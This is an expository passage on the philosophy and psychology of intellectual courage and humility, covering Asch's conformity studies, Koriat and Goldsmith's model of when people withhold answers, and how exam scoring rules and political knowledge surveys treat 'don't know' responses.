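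Roberts and Wood (2007), in *Intellectual virtues*, give fear a larger role. They see courage as the ability to withstand or overcome fears that would otherwise interfere with thinking and inquiry. The feared harm can be unreal, since people also fear things that would do them good, such as learning the truth about themselves. Someone who has lost a fear by facing the same threat many times can still be courageous, but it would be harder for them to call Murrow courageous if he had never been afraid. They pair courage with caution, the disposition to fear the right things to the right degree.

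Kidd, in *Epistemic Courage and the Harms of Epistemic Life*, insists that epistemic courage requires facing genuine harms, because he thinks the virtue includes judging dangers well. He and Baehr would disagree about a student whom Baehr calls Shy Di. She is terrified, without grounds, that talking to strangers at university will cause a breakdown, but she enrols anyway because she loves knowledge. Baehr regards this as genuine virtue. Baehr seems to be right, since Di has the strength that courage is supposed to be, and her poor judgement of danger is a separate fault. His view also suits measurement better, because a researcher who wants to know how much courage an answer took has to find out how dangerous it looked to the person who gave it.

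The danger also differs from person to person. Kidd points out that an esteemed senior professor can lose a kind of reputation that someone just out of graduate school doesn't have. The newcomer, however, can lose a career. So saying "I don't know" may take courage for one of them but not the other.

### Whether a crank can be courageous

James Montmarquet's account of courage, as Kidd reports it, is roughly that a courageous person cares about truth and defends beliefs he takes to be justified until someone reasonably persuades him that they are false. By this account, a man who has spent twenty years and all his savings on a perpetual motion machine while physicists laughed at him seems courageous, provided he sincerely cares about the truth. He thinks his belief is justified, and nobody has persuaded him otherwise. Kidd has a different objection, that the account is too narrow. A lifelong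 religious believer who starts listening to atheist podcasts may need courage to question a belief rather than defend it.

Baehr can call the inventor courageous without calling his courage a virtue. It is a virtue only if he can reasonably think that carrying on may help him reach the truth. In Baehr's second version of the Di example, the only university she can attend is so bad that she would learn more on her own. Enrolling is still brave in a sense, but too quixotic to be virtuous. The knowledge must also be worth the risk, given how severe and how likely the harm is. This standard applies to the pursuit rather than to the belief, so a scientist can virtuously test a theory that is probably false.

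Roberts and Wood could say that the inventor has courage but lacks caution, because he is not afraid enough of believing something false. They also describe the opposite failing, scrupulosity. A student whom many of his professors considered the best they had ever taught entered a leading doctoral programme in philosophy. He could think of powerful objections to anything he wrote, so he never finished his papers, and he failed out in his first year. Someone like this may withhold answers for years because he is too afraid of error, which is neither humility nor courage.

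On all of these accounts, a crank can be intellectually courageous. That seems correct, and it means that a person's willingness to stand alone is no evidence that he is right. A definition from the Foundation for Critical Thinking's *Develop Intellectual Courage* is harder for a crank to meet, because it requires a willingness to assess fairly the ideas one reacts to most strongly and to analyse the beliefs one holds dear. But this is close to open-mindedness, and it leaves out the reporter who already knows the truth and risks his job by publishing it.

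### A dissenter, an expert and a junior pharmacist

A person can be both humble and courageous, even though humility seems to involve giving way and courage standing firm. Baehr describes a dissenter who was both. In the late 1960s the astrophysicist John Bahcall calculated how many neutrinos, a kind of particle produced in the sun, should reach the Earth. His collaborator Raymond Davis looked for them with a vat of cleaning fluid deep in a South Dakota gold mine and found only a third of the expected number. For thirty years they faced pressure to change their views. Around 2000, new data showed that both had been right. Some of the neutrinos had changed into forms that Davis's apparatus could not detect.

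Every year, Bahcall examined processes that other people thought he had left out and showed that they did not matter, however sure he already was that those people were wrong. He took the possibility of his own error seriously and kept his result because it survived the checks. His conduct would have been just as humble and brave if the result had turned out to be wrong.

Suppose the chairman of a panel asks an economist where interest rates will be in two years. She has no idea, but the audience has paid for a forecast. Saying "I don't know" is humble because she owns a limitation. It also takes courage if she expects to lose standing or the next invitation, but not if nobody would hold the answer against her.

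Saying "I don't know" can also be cowardly. Kidd reports that many climate scientists say they understate their conclusions or move to safer topics because they reasonably fear attack, and he does not blame them. But a scientist who says "we can't be sure" out of fear knows more than she admits, and a researcher who counted her answer as humility would be mistaken.

The last case is a junior pharmacist who notices that a consultant has mistakenly prescribed ten times the usual dose, but says nothing. She may assume that she is wrong because she is only a junior, which gives her limitations too much weight. Whitcomb and colleagues call this failing servility. Or she may be sure of the mistake but afraid of the consultant, in which case she lacks courage. In either case, the humble response would have been to remember her inexperience, look up the dose and report what she found.

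So humility conflicts with courage only if humility means deference. If it means owning one's limitations, being humble requires deferring only when the other person is better placed to judge. That follows from the definitions, but the two qualities might still conflict in actual people. Someone who often thinks about what she may have got wrong could find it harder to speak up, even though humility doesn't require her to keep quiet.

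### People with little power

The pharmacist probably hears enough about her limitations already. Many writers have objected that humility is poor advice for people like her and people in far worse positions. In *The Puzzle of Humility and Disparity*, Whitcomb and colleagues quote Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved, on religious people in the South who thought God required them to wear their chains "with meekness and humility". The philosopher Robin Dillon argues that praising humility for its usefulness to others "borders on sinister", because people who think submission makes them good are easier to dominate. Nancy Daukas objects to the idea that humble people care little about status, because members of oppressed groups have to care how the powerful see them.

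Whitcomb and colleagues concede that humility matters more for oppressors than for the oppressed, who have more need of courage, self-respect and pride, and that better laws may matter more than anyone's virtues. They also agree with Douglass that too much of the trait of humility can lead people to defer to those who are in the wrong. But they argue that the virtue differs from the trait because it includes the practical judgement to know when, how and towards whom to own a limitation.

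They add that intellectual humility can help people with little power, because it discourages beliefs that go beyond the evidence, including the belief that they are inferior. It can also make a brave project more realistic. Daryl Davis, a black musician who has gradually persuaded several members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it, accepts that he cannot change their minds overnight and compares the work to losing weight.

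This is a good defence of the definition, since someone with sound judgement about when to defer will not defer to a slaveholder. It is less useful to somebody who has to decide what to do, because the advice depends on who is right, and a flat-earther also thinks that he is. People may also understand humility differently from the definition. A nervous employee whose manager tells her to be humbler will probably take it as an instruction to be quiet. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still lists as a key question whether one can recommend intellectual humility to people with less power.

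### Asch's experiments on dissent

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how often people abandon an answer they can see is right. In the version he described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), seven to nine male students looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines matched it in length. Only one was a real participant, and he answered near the end. The others worked for Asch and all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds.

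People who judged the lines without group pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 participants accepted the group's wrong answer on 36.8% of the rigged rounds, or between four and five times each on average. About a quarter of them never did. In another version, where one other person in the group gave the correct answer, participants made about a quarter as many errors.

Asch also interviewed the participants, and people who had behaved alike gave very different reasons. Some who held out trusted their own eyes. Others came to believe that the majority was right but felt a duty to report what they saw, which is perhaps the closest anyone in the experiment came to combining humility and courage. Among those who gave in, some concluded that they were wrong, and some did not want to spoil the results. Others took their disagreement with the group as a sign of a general defect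 in themselves, which they felt they had to hide.

The experiments are strong evidence that a unanimous group makes dissent difficult, but we can learn little from them about anyone's character. Each participant judged lines among fellow students in a single session, and a man who held out there might never contradict his employer. The large effect of one ally suggests that his surroundings would matter a great deal. Giving in is not clearly a vice, because disagreement from seven people with normal eyesight is some reason to think you are wrong. The participants also had to name a line, so nobody could show humility or courage by saying "I can't tell any more".

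### Questionnaires about courage

Measures of intellectual courage are much less developed than measures of humility. Some scales cover courage in general. For example, Peter Norton and Brandon Weiss's Courage Measure, published in 2009, asks people whether they face things that frighten them. In a small pilot study of people with a strong fear of spiders, those who scored higher moved closer to a display of preserved spiders, even after the researchers allowed for differences in fear.

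Comparing a scale with behaviour is the right kind of check, but this comparison doesn't validate it as a measure of intellectual courage. Someone could approach a tarantula and still be unable to tell a seminar that she has not read Kant. The questions would also be a poor fit for Baehr's fearless Murrow, since he has no fear to face. A scale of intellectual courage would need evidence that high scorers admit ignorance or voice dissent when they expect to suffer for it. It would also have to distinguish them from people who simply enjoy arguing.

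### What admitting limits does to trust

How much courage it takes to say "I don't know" depends on how much people expect it to harm them, and they may overestimate the harm. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) examined this for scientists in five preregistered studies with 2,034 people in total. In the first study, people who saw scientists as more intellectually humble also considered them more trustworthy. The causation could run in either direction, since people may credit scientists they already trust with other good qualities, including humility.

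The next three studies were experiments in which participants read about a scientist described as either high or low in intellectual humility. Those who read about the humble scientist trusted the scientist more and were more inclined to believe the research. Koetke and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on the scientist's gender in one study or on race in another. This is mildly encouraging for people who fear that only the privileged can show humility without being penalized, but the participants were members of the public, who don't decide whether a scientist is promoted.

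Because the experiments compared high humility with low, part of the difference may be a penalty for seeming arrogant rather than a reward for humility. Reading that a scientist is humble is also different from hearing her admit that she does not know. The fifth study came closer to testing such an admission, because it looked at ways scientists can convey humility themselves. Koetke told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024) that openness about the changing science of COVID and the limits of their knowledge had helped scientists express humility and gain trust. But an admission also gives listeners information about the research, so they may trust the scientist more for her honesty and believe her finding less, which is the right response if the finding is shaky.

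## How people decide to say "I don't know"

Two honest witnesses may remember a getaway car equally well, but one tells the police it was blue and the other says she doesn't know, because she needs to be surer before she answers. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, proposed a model of this decision and tested it by paying students for right answers and fining them for wrong ones.

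### From the question to the answer

Suppose a student has to name the capital of Australia. She searches her memory, and her best candidate is Canberra. She judges it 70% likely to be right and compares that figure with her report criterion, the level of confidence she requires before giving an answer. She answers "Canberra" if her criterion is 60%, but says "I don't know" if it is 80%. If no plausible city comes to mind, her best candidate is a wild guess with almost no chance of being right.

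Koriat and Goldsmith call judging a candidate answer "monitoring" and deciding whether to give or withhold it "control." They leave open how people search their memories and where their confidence comes from. They also don't assume that people think in percentages, only that people behave roughly as if they did.

People who often say "I don't know" may have different reasons. They may know very little, know a good deal but underrate their answers, or judge their answers correctly but insist on near certainty before giving them. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, add that people differ in how closely their decisions follow their confidence. Someone who underrates her answers misjudges her own knowledge, but insisting on near certainty may be sensible when a wrong answer could do serious harm.

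Withholding answers affects both the quantity and the accuracy of what a person reports. Suppose five people were at a meeting and a witness names three of them. The quantity of her report is 60%, or three of the five names, and its accuracy is 100% because every name she gave was right. If she also names someone who wasn't there, the quantity stays at 60% but the accuracy drops to 75%. The two figures are always equal on a test where people must answer every question, so they can differ only when people may say "I don't know".

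### Where to set the criterion

How sure a person should be before answering depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right will earn, on average,

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c* points.

Answering raises the expected score when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 0.25, the best criterion is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the best strategy includes giving many answers that are probably wrong. With a penalty of 1 the criterion is 0.5, and with a penalty of 4 it is 0.8. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the criterion is zero and admitting ignorance never improves the expected score.

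Take a student whose confidence in her answers to ten questions is .95, .90, .90, .85, .70, .60, .50, .40, .30 and .20. Suppose she is well calibrated, so that these are also the true chances that each answer is right. Adding up the chances gives the number of right answers she can expect:

| Questions answered | Expected right | Expected wrong | Accuracy | Score if *c* = 0.25 | Score if *c* = 1 | Score if *c* = 4 |
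|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6.3 | 3.7 | 63% | 5.4 | 2.6 | −8.5 |
| The first six | 4.9 | 1.1 | 82% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| The first four | 3.6 | 0.4 | 90% | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

A different row scores best under each penalty, although the student knows the same things in all of them. As she gets stricter, she also gives up more right answers for each point of accuracy she gains. When she goes from ten answers to six, she loses 1.4 right answers and her accuracy rises by 19 percentage points. When she goes from six to four, she loses almost as many, 1.3, but her accuracy rises by only 8 points. Koriat and Goldsmith found the same pattern when they simulated a person with well-calibrated confidence.

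The formula assumes that people want the highest average score and that admitting ignorance carries no penalty. Outside a test, there often is one. If saying "I don't know" loses *d* points, perhaps through embarrassment, then answering gives a better average result whenever *p* is greater than (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, the criterion falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Someone who dreads looking ignorant will therefore bluff more than someone who doesn't, even if both judge their own knowledge equally well and choose the best criterion for the penalties they feel. In this way, humility could affect how often people say "I don't know" without making them better at telling what they know.

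### Paying students to be accurate

In Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, 71 undergraduates at the University of Haifa took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some wrote in their answers and others chose from five options. They first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. They then took the same test again, but could skip questions. They earned one shekel, about 50 cents at the time, for each right answer and lost either one shekel or ten, depending on their group, for each wrong one.

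Students who wrote in their answers got 47% right when they had to answer everything. When they could skip questions and a mistake cost one shekel, 76% of the answers they gave were right, but they correctly answered 38% of all the questions, down from 47%. When a mistake cost ten shekels, 88% of the answers given were right.

The students facing the large penalty already knew more, so Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this difference. Across both kinds of test, adjusted accuracy was 89% with the large penalty and 81% with the small one, while adjusted quantity was 39% with the large penalty and 45% with the small one. The larger penalty made students more accurate, but it also made them withhold more correct answers.

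The researchers estimated each student's criterion as the confidence level that best separated the answers the student gave from those the student withheld. This criterion averaged .61 with the small penalty and .84 with the large one. The formula gives .50 and .91, so the students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. Part of the shortfall with the large penalty may be due to a promise that nobody would have to pay for losses, which gave students who expected to finish below zero little reason to avoid another mistake.

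A simple cut-off of this kind accounted for 92% of the students' decisions. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off that best fitted each student, but it is still high. Among students who wrote in their answers, confidence had a correlation of .97 with giving the answer and .87 with being right (both are gamma correlations, which use only the order of the ratings). So students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, probably because they had nothing better to go by.

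Rating every answer first might have made students think about their confidence more than usual. In a second experiment, half the participants took the test that allowed skipping first and the one that required every answer second. The order made little difference to the overall pattern, although students who rated their answers first tended to set a stricter criterion, averaging .75 rather than .56.

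### When confidence is no guide

Withholding doubtful answers improves accuracy only if the doubtful answers are more often wrong. Suppose the student with ten questions has the same confidence ratings as before, but each of her answers has a 63% chance of being right, however confident she is in it. If she gives only the four answers she is surest of, she can expect 2.5 of them to be right, which is still 63%. Withholding the other six loses her 3.8 right answers on average and doesn't improve her accuracy. Whenever all the answers are equally likely to be right, her expected accuracy is the same no matter which answers she gives or how many.

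Her average confidence in this example is 63%, so she isn't overconfident overall, but she can't tell which of her answers are right. Conversely, Koriat and Goldsmith point out that someone who gave all her right answers a confidence of .41 and all her wrong ones .40 would be badly calibrated but could separate them perfectly. If she set her criterion between the two figures, she would give all her right answers and withhold the wrong ones.

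Their second experiment tested how much this matters. Thirty students answered 90 questions, including a set of ordinary questions and a set of deceptive ones that readily bring a wrong answer to mind. For example, many people confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia, or Mozart or Beethoven as the composer of Schubert's "Unfinished Symphony". The penalty for a wrong answer again equaled the reward for a right one.

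Being allowed to skip questions raised students' accuracy from 28% to 75% on the ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on the deceptive ones, so about four in five of the answers they chose to give to deceptive questions were wrong. Their criteria were similar for both sets, at .68 and .63, but the correlation between confidence and being right was .90 for the ordinary questions and .26 for the deceptive ones.

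The deceptive questions were also harder, which could have explained the result. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore mixed some of the ordinary questions with very difficult ones that students could seldom think of any answer to. When students had to answer everything, they got 11% of this mixed set right, about the same as for the deceptive set. When they could skip questions, their accuracy on the mixed set rose to 63%. This comparison is the paper's strongest evidence that people's knowledge and their awareness of what they know have separate effects on what they report.

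Koriat (1995) examined why the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer one can't currently recall, is inaccurate for some questions. The feeling was stronger for questions that tend to bring an answer to mind, right or wrong. People with a stronger feeling were more likely to recognise the correct answer later if the question was one that mostly elicits right answers, but the feeling was useless or even misleading for questions that mostly elicit wrong ones. Koriat concluded that people have no special access to what is in their memories beyond what they can retrieve.

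If he is right, a person who confidently says "Sydney" may not be at fault, because she used a cue that works well on most other questions. A researcher comparing people's self-knowledge therefore has to choose questions carefully, because a test full of deceptive ones would make almost everyone's self-knowledge look poor.

### Permission to say it

People also need to think of "I don't know" as an acceptable answer. Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat, in *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting*, describe an experiment in which Nathan Weber and Timothy Perfect showed witnesses a single suspect and asked whether this was the culprit. When the researchers didn't mention the option of saying "don't know", 98% of witnesses answered yes or no. When they offered it explicitly, false identifications fell by almost half, with no drop in correct identifications. The witnesses evidently had useful doubts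 that they would not have reported without being offered the option.

Children can also improve their accuracy by withholding answers. Koriat, Goldsmith and two colleagues showed 8- to 12-year-olds a slide show about an incident on the way to a family picnic. In one experiment, the children's accuracy was 68% when they had to answer every question and 81% when they could withhold answers. With a stronger reward for accuracy, it was 88%.

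Children, however, are easier to push into answering than adults. Claudia Roebers and Olivia Fernandez asked 6- to 8-year-olds and adults about details that a video had never shown, so "I don't know" was the right response. When the questions were neutral, both groups said it fairly often. When the wording suggested a particular answer and accuracy wasn't rewarded, children said "I don't know" only 30% of the time, and adults only 57%.

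### Higham's SAT experiments

In *No Special K!*, Higham (2007) studied the same decision with questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. He took away either 0.25 or 4 points for each error. When a right answer earns 1 point, the formula gives a best criterion of 0.2 for the small penalty and 0.8 for the large one. Higham also collected people's best guesses for the questions they had left blank, to see which they would have got right. In a second, computerised experiment, he added confidence ratings and varied whether people received feedback.

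Higham analysed the results with signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed for decisions based on unclear evidence, such as whether a faint sound was there. The theory is usually used to measure two things separately: how well someone can tell a sound from silence, and how willing she is to say "yes". Higham used it to measure how well people can tell their own right answers from wrong ones, and how willing they are to give an answer. Researchers call this a Type-2 analysis.

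In Higham's analysis, students had partial knowledge, whereas exam boards that deduct marks for wrong answers have often assumed that students either know an answer or guess blindly. Higham tested this assumption by moving an imaginary cut-off along the confidence scale and plotting the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The plot should be a straight line if students either know or guess, but that model was inadequate. A better model had two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for the evidence behind right answers and the other, centred lower, for the evidence behind wrong ones. Each student therefore had to choose a level of confidence below which to say "I don't know".

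Higham presented his method as an alternative to Koriat and Goldsmith's that reveals things theirs does not. Goldsmith and Koriat reply that the underlying psychology is essentially the same and that the dispute is about measurement. Higham's measures can be calculated from people's decisions to answer or skip, without any confidence ratings. But if two students know equally much and one answers more questions, she may think her answers are better than they are, or she may be more willing to take risks. Higham's measure of willingness to answer combines these two factors, whereas confidence ratings can separate them.

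For research on humility, separating overconfidence from willingness to guess seems worth the extra trouble, because a student who knowingly takes a risk on an answer hasn't misjudged herself. Goldsmith and Koriat's method also shows whether people act on their confidence. In one experiment they describe, older adults relied on their confidence less than younger adults did. Higham's method is convenient when nobody has collected confidence ratings, but it assumes that people felt less sure of every question they skipped.

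Goldsmith and Koriat also report a study by Ella Notea-Koren of a multiple-choice aptitude test. How well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones helped predict their first-year university grades, even after accounting for their test scores. This suggests that the ability matters outside the laboratory, although we can't tell how much from a single study of one test.

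### A vaguer answer

Someone who is unsure can also give a less precise answer. A witness who isn't sure a man was 5 feet 11 inches tall may be certain he was "fairly tall". Psychologists call the precision of an answer its grain size. A vaguer answer is more likely to be right but less useful, much as withholding answers raises accuracy but reduces the number of answers given.

In 2002, Goldsmith, Koriat and Anat Weinberg-Eliezer asked people for numbers and dates, such as the year Boris Becker last won the men's final at Wimbledon. People gave a precise answer (a three-year range, for Becker) and a vague one (a ten-year range). They then chose which of the two they would give if they were an expert witness before a government committee. They chose the precise answer about 40% of the time.

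They chose sensibly between precise and vague answers. About half of the precise answers they chose were right, compared with a fifth of those they rejected. Overall, about 60% of their chosen answers were right. The figure would have been about 30% if they had always been precise and about 75% if they had always been vague.

Goldsmith and Koriat explain these choices by proposing that people follow a simple rule and give the most precise answer that meets their criterion. As this rule predicts, people's choices depended mainly on how sure they were of the precise answer. If people instead weighed how likely and how useful each answer was and picked the one with the best combination, being surer of the vague answer should have made them more inclined to choose it, but the researchers found no such effect.

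The rule also suggests when people will say "I don't know". In another experiment, people could choose the precise answer, the vague one or neither. On average, they gave the precise answer if their confidence in it was above about .83. Otherwise, they considered the vague answer, gave it if it met the same standard, and said "I don't know" if it didn't.

But outside the laboratory people can make an answer as vague as they like, so by this rule they would never need to say "I don't know". For example, anyone can be sure that Neil Armstrong walked on the moon between 1950 and 2007. Goldsmith and Koriat therefore had people read a story about a bar-room argument and answer questions about it with ranges of any width. People still said "I don't know" 18% of the time overall, and the rate rose from 13% straight after reading to 24% a week later.

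These people had some information about the answers but chose not to give it. When the researchers later asked them to give a range they were completely sure of for the questions they had declined, their ranges were about half as wide as those of people who had read the story with the numbers blacked out. Their ranges were also more likely to contain the right number than ranges of the same width based on common sense.

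Goldsmith and Koriat propose that people also have a minimum standard of usefulness. Telling a detective that Benny drank between 0 and 15 beers is true but unhelpful. People say "I don't know" when any answer they are sure enough of would be too vague to be worth giving. This explanation fits the results well, although some participants may have said "I don't know" just because it was quicker than working out a range.

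When people can't say "I don't know", they have to break one of the two standards. Rakefet Ackerman and Goldsmith found in 2008 that people with very poor knowledge tended to give fairly precise answers in which they had little confidence. Goldsmith and Koriat suggest that people do this because listeners notice a uselessly vague answer at once but may not discover a wrong one until later, if ever. Listeners also encourage precision. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster found in 1995 that people preferred an inflation forecast of 5–6% to one of 0–80%, even when the true figure was 7%. An economist whose honest estimate is a very wide range may therefore do better to say that she doesn't know.

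### Knowing at once that one doesn't know

People sometimes say "I don't know" too quickly to have weighed many possible answers. If asked for the first name of the prime minister's dentist, most people can immediately say they don't know. They don't seem to go through all the dentists they have heard of.

In 1976, Paul Kolers and Sandra Palef asked people whether they had ever visited various cities. People who had not were fastest to say so for Asian cities, slower for European ones and slowest for North American ones. The time seems to have depended on how familiar the city was, presumably because a familiar name brings more to mind that needs checking. People do not seem to have been checking each name against a complete list of their travels, since every "no" should then have taken about the same time.

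Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed in 1981 that people decide to say "I don't know" in two stages. They first look for anything they know that is relevant to the question. If they find nothing, they quickly say "I don't know". Otherwise, they have to check whether what they found answers the question, so an eventual "I don't know" takes longer. A person who knows a few facts about Canberra may take longer to admit that she doesn't know its population than someone who has never heard of the city.

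The proposal implies that people can take longer to say "I don't know" when they have been told that a fact is unknown. Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, tested this with short stories. Some stories stated that a particular fact was unknown, while others did not mention it. In certain conditions, readers said "don't know" faster when the story had not mentioned the fact. An explicit statement gives readers something relevant to find and examine, which takes time, even though it also gives the correct response.

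In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, people quickly say "I don't know" when their memory search produces no candidate worth judging. An empty search is usually, but not always, a good sign that the person doesn't know. In *What does a person in a "TOT" state know* ("TOT" stands for "tip of the tongue"), people who said they did not know a word could still correctly detect some partial information about it. Some of this came from knowing what words of that kind are generally like, but some was specific to the missing word.

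## What a "don't know" answer shows in exams and surveys

An examiner who finds a blank on a multiple-choice paper can't tell whether the student didn't know the answer or was too cautious to give one. A telephone interviewer who hears "don't know" has the same problem. Laboratory researchers can ask for best guesses and confidence ratings, but most exams and surveys record only the answer.

### Three ways to mark an exam

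Number-right scoring gives a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student should answer every question.

Some exams use a correction for guessing instead. If *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *k* the number of options per question, the score is

*S* = *R* − *W*/(*k* − 1).

With five options, each wrong answer subtracts a quarter of a point. A student who guesses blindly on ten questions can expect two right answers and eight wrong ones, for a score of 2 − 8/4 = 0, the same as if she had left them blank. So blind guessing gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out some options still gains by guessing.

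Confidence-weighted marking makes students say how sure they are. In a scheme that Tony Gardner-Medwin developed at University College London, they choose one of three confidence levels for each answer. Depending on the level, a right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. The lowest level is best when the answer has less than a 67% chance of being right, and the highest is best above 80%.

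Suppose Nadia and Tom know exactly the same things and take an exam of 50 five-option questions. Each is sure of 30 answers and right about all of them. Each can narrow another 10 questions to two options and has no idea about the last 10. Nadia answers everything, guessing where she is unsure, so she can expect 30 + 5 + 2 = 37 right answers and 13 wrong ones. Tom is more cautious and answers only the 30 he is sure of, unless the rules give him a reason to guess.

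| Scoring rule | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Number right | 37 | 30 |
| Correction for guessing | 33.75 | 30 |
| Confidence-weighted, if both answer everything and rate themselves honestly (out of 150) | 97 | 97 |

The correction roughly halves Nadia's lead. The remaining lead comes entirely from the ten questions that both students half knew. Under confidence-weighted marking her lead disappears, because Tom can answer the doubtful questions at the lowest confidence level without risking any marks.

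Reporting confidence honestly matters a good deal in the last row. If Nadia claimed the highest confidence for her ten half-known answers, her expected total would fall to 77. If Tom gave his 30 certain answers only the middle level, he would get 67. The scheme therefore penalizes students for understating their confidence as well as overstating it, and their grades depend partly on how well they judge their own knowledge. A teacher who doesn't want to grade that would do better to use number-right scoring and tell everyone to guess.

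### The crossed-out answer

Koriat and Goldsmith (1998), in *The Role of Metacognitive Processes in the Regulation of Memory Performance*, describe an examiner who reads a short answer that a student has crossed out and finds that it is correct. Should he get credit? He evidently had the answer in his memory, but he judged it wrong. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so crossing it out could not have helped his score. Koriat and Goldsmith suggest that he may have wanted to be accurate or to avoid looking foolish.

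They think the decision depends on what the exam is supposed to assess, and they ask whether anyone would want to hire a doctor or an engineer who couldn't tell what she knew from what she didn't. That is a good reason to withhold the credit in a medical exam, since a patient gets no benefit from a diagnosis that the doctor has crossed out. It is a weaker reason in a school history test. (A teacher who always gave the credit would also soon meet students who wrote down four answers and crossed out all of them.)

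They propose reporting how many right answers a student would have given, and how accurate she would have been, at each of eleven report criteria from 0 to 1. This is informative but would be awkward to turn into a grade.

Koriat and Goldsmith also doubt that the correction for guessing removes the effects of caution. Some tests only tell students to use partial knowledge but avoid wild guessing, so each student has to decide how much knowledge is enough to answer. Even students who know the exact scoring formula don't always choose the best strategy under it.

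### Who leaves questions blank

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave 406 men and women practice questions from SAT history tests and varied whether a wrong answer carried a penalty. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women skipped significantly more questions than men when there was one, although Baldiga found no difference between them in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions also scored worse than equally knowledgeable people who didn't.

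So people can leave a question blank for reasons other than ignorance, low confidence or a general dislike of risk. These reasons could include humility, a particular dislike of being wrong or a different idea of what the examiner wants, but the experiment can't show which of them apply.

A much larger test came when Chile removed penalties for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020) reports that the change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed gender gaps in scores, mainly among high performers, and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

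The gender gap in skipped questions varies by subject. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* analyses data from Turkey's college admissions test, where women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track but not in the others. Among the quantitative students, the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, and it reversed in literature. A general tendency for women to be more cautious or humbler than men would not explain that reversal. The International Economic Association's *Gender and task rewards in exams* also describes women omitting answers in male-dominated subjects such as physics and mathematics, and suggests that gender stereotypes play a part.

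Penalties for wrong answers don't always put women at a disadvantage. For *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Perrone and Funk (2016) gave more than 500 students at a Spanish university a microeconomics exam and randomly varied which questions carried penalties. Women did better than men on both parts of the exam, and their lead was greater on the part with penalties. Attitudes to risk affected how students answered but not their overall scores. Penalties favoured the most able students, who in this course were more likely to be women.

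### Does "don't know" hide political knowledge?

Political scientists measure how much the public knows about politics with questions such as how long a US president's term lasts. They usually count the right answers, so "don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Respondents have nothing at stake in answering correctly, though a wrong answer may embarrass them in front of the interviewer.

Jeffery Mondak challenged this practice in *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (1999), showing that wrong answers and "don't knows" behave differently in statistical analyses and so should not be grouped together. He gave two likely reasons for the difference. Some people who say "don't know" may partly know the answer, and personality may affect who guesses. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) give self-confidence and willingness to take risks as examples of the traits he and others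 had in mind. Mondak recommended asking closed questions, which list the possible answers, and leaving "don't know" off the list.

The best-known application of his argument is to the finding that men score higher than women on political knowledge. Lizotte and Sidman (2009), in *Explaining the Gender Gap in Political Knowledge*, combined American surveys from 1972 to 2004. In the eleven that recorded "don't know" separately, 14.8% of the 7,558 men gave that answer, compared with 23% of the 9,115 women. Lizotte and Sidman then used a statistical model that allows for correct guesses. Adjusting for men's greater readiness to guess reduced the gap in knowledge by about 36%.

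In *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge*, Winkler (2024) analysed answers from 950 American high-school seniors. When she counted "don't know" as a wrong answer, the average young man had a 79% chance of answering a question correctly and the average young woman 70%. She then modelled separately whether students attempted an answer and whether the attempt was right, which reduced the gender gap in knowledge by 44% on the model's scale. Students varied far more in their readiness to answer than in their knowledge.

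In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008) directly tested whether people who say "don't know" have partial knowledge. They gave people a "don't know" option, then asked those who chose it for their best guess. Partial knowledge should have made these guesses more accurate than chance, but they were statistically no better than chance.

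Robert Luskin and John Bullock reached the same conclusion in 2011 by randomly varying how far the wording of two national surveys encouraged or discouraged "don't know" responses. The blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011) quotes their finding that discouraging the response made the public look only slightly more knowledgeable on open questions, where people supplied their own answers. The improvement on closed questions was spurious.

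Suppose that 40 out of 100 people know the answer to a question with three options and 60 don't. If those 60 all say "don't know", 40% of the group answers correctly. If they all have to guess, 20 of them will be right by luck, and the figure rises to 60% although nobody knows more. The correction for guessing subtracts half the number of wrong answers, which brings the figure back to 40% (60 − 40/2 = 40). In *A Measurement Gap*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) apply such a correction to Luskin and Bullock's figures. Where the wording discouraged "don't know", 60.7% of answers were right before the correction and 47.1% after it.

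The correction for guessing is imperfect because it assumes that every wrong answer was a blind guess. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia isn't guessing, so subtracting a fraction of a point for lucky guesses she is assumed to have made on other questions makes the group seem to know less than it does.

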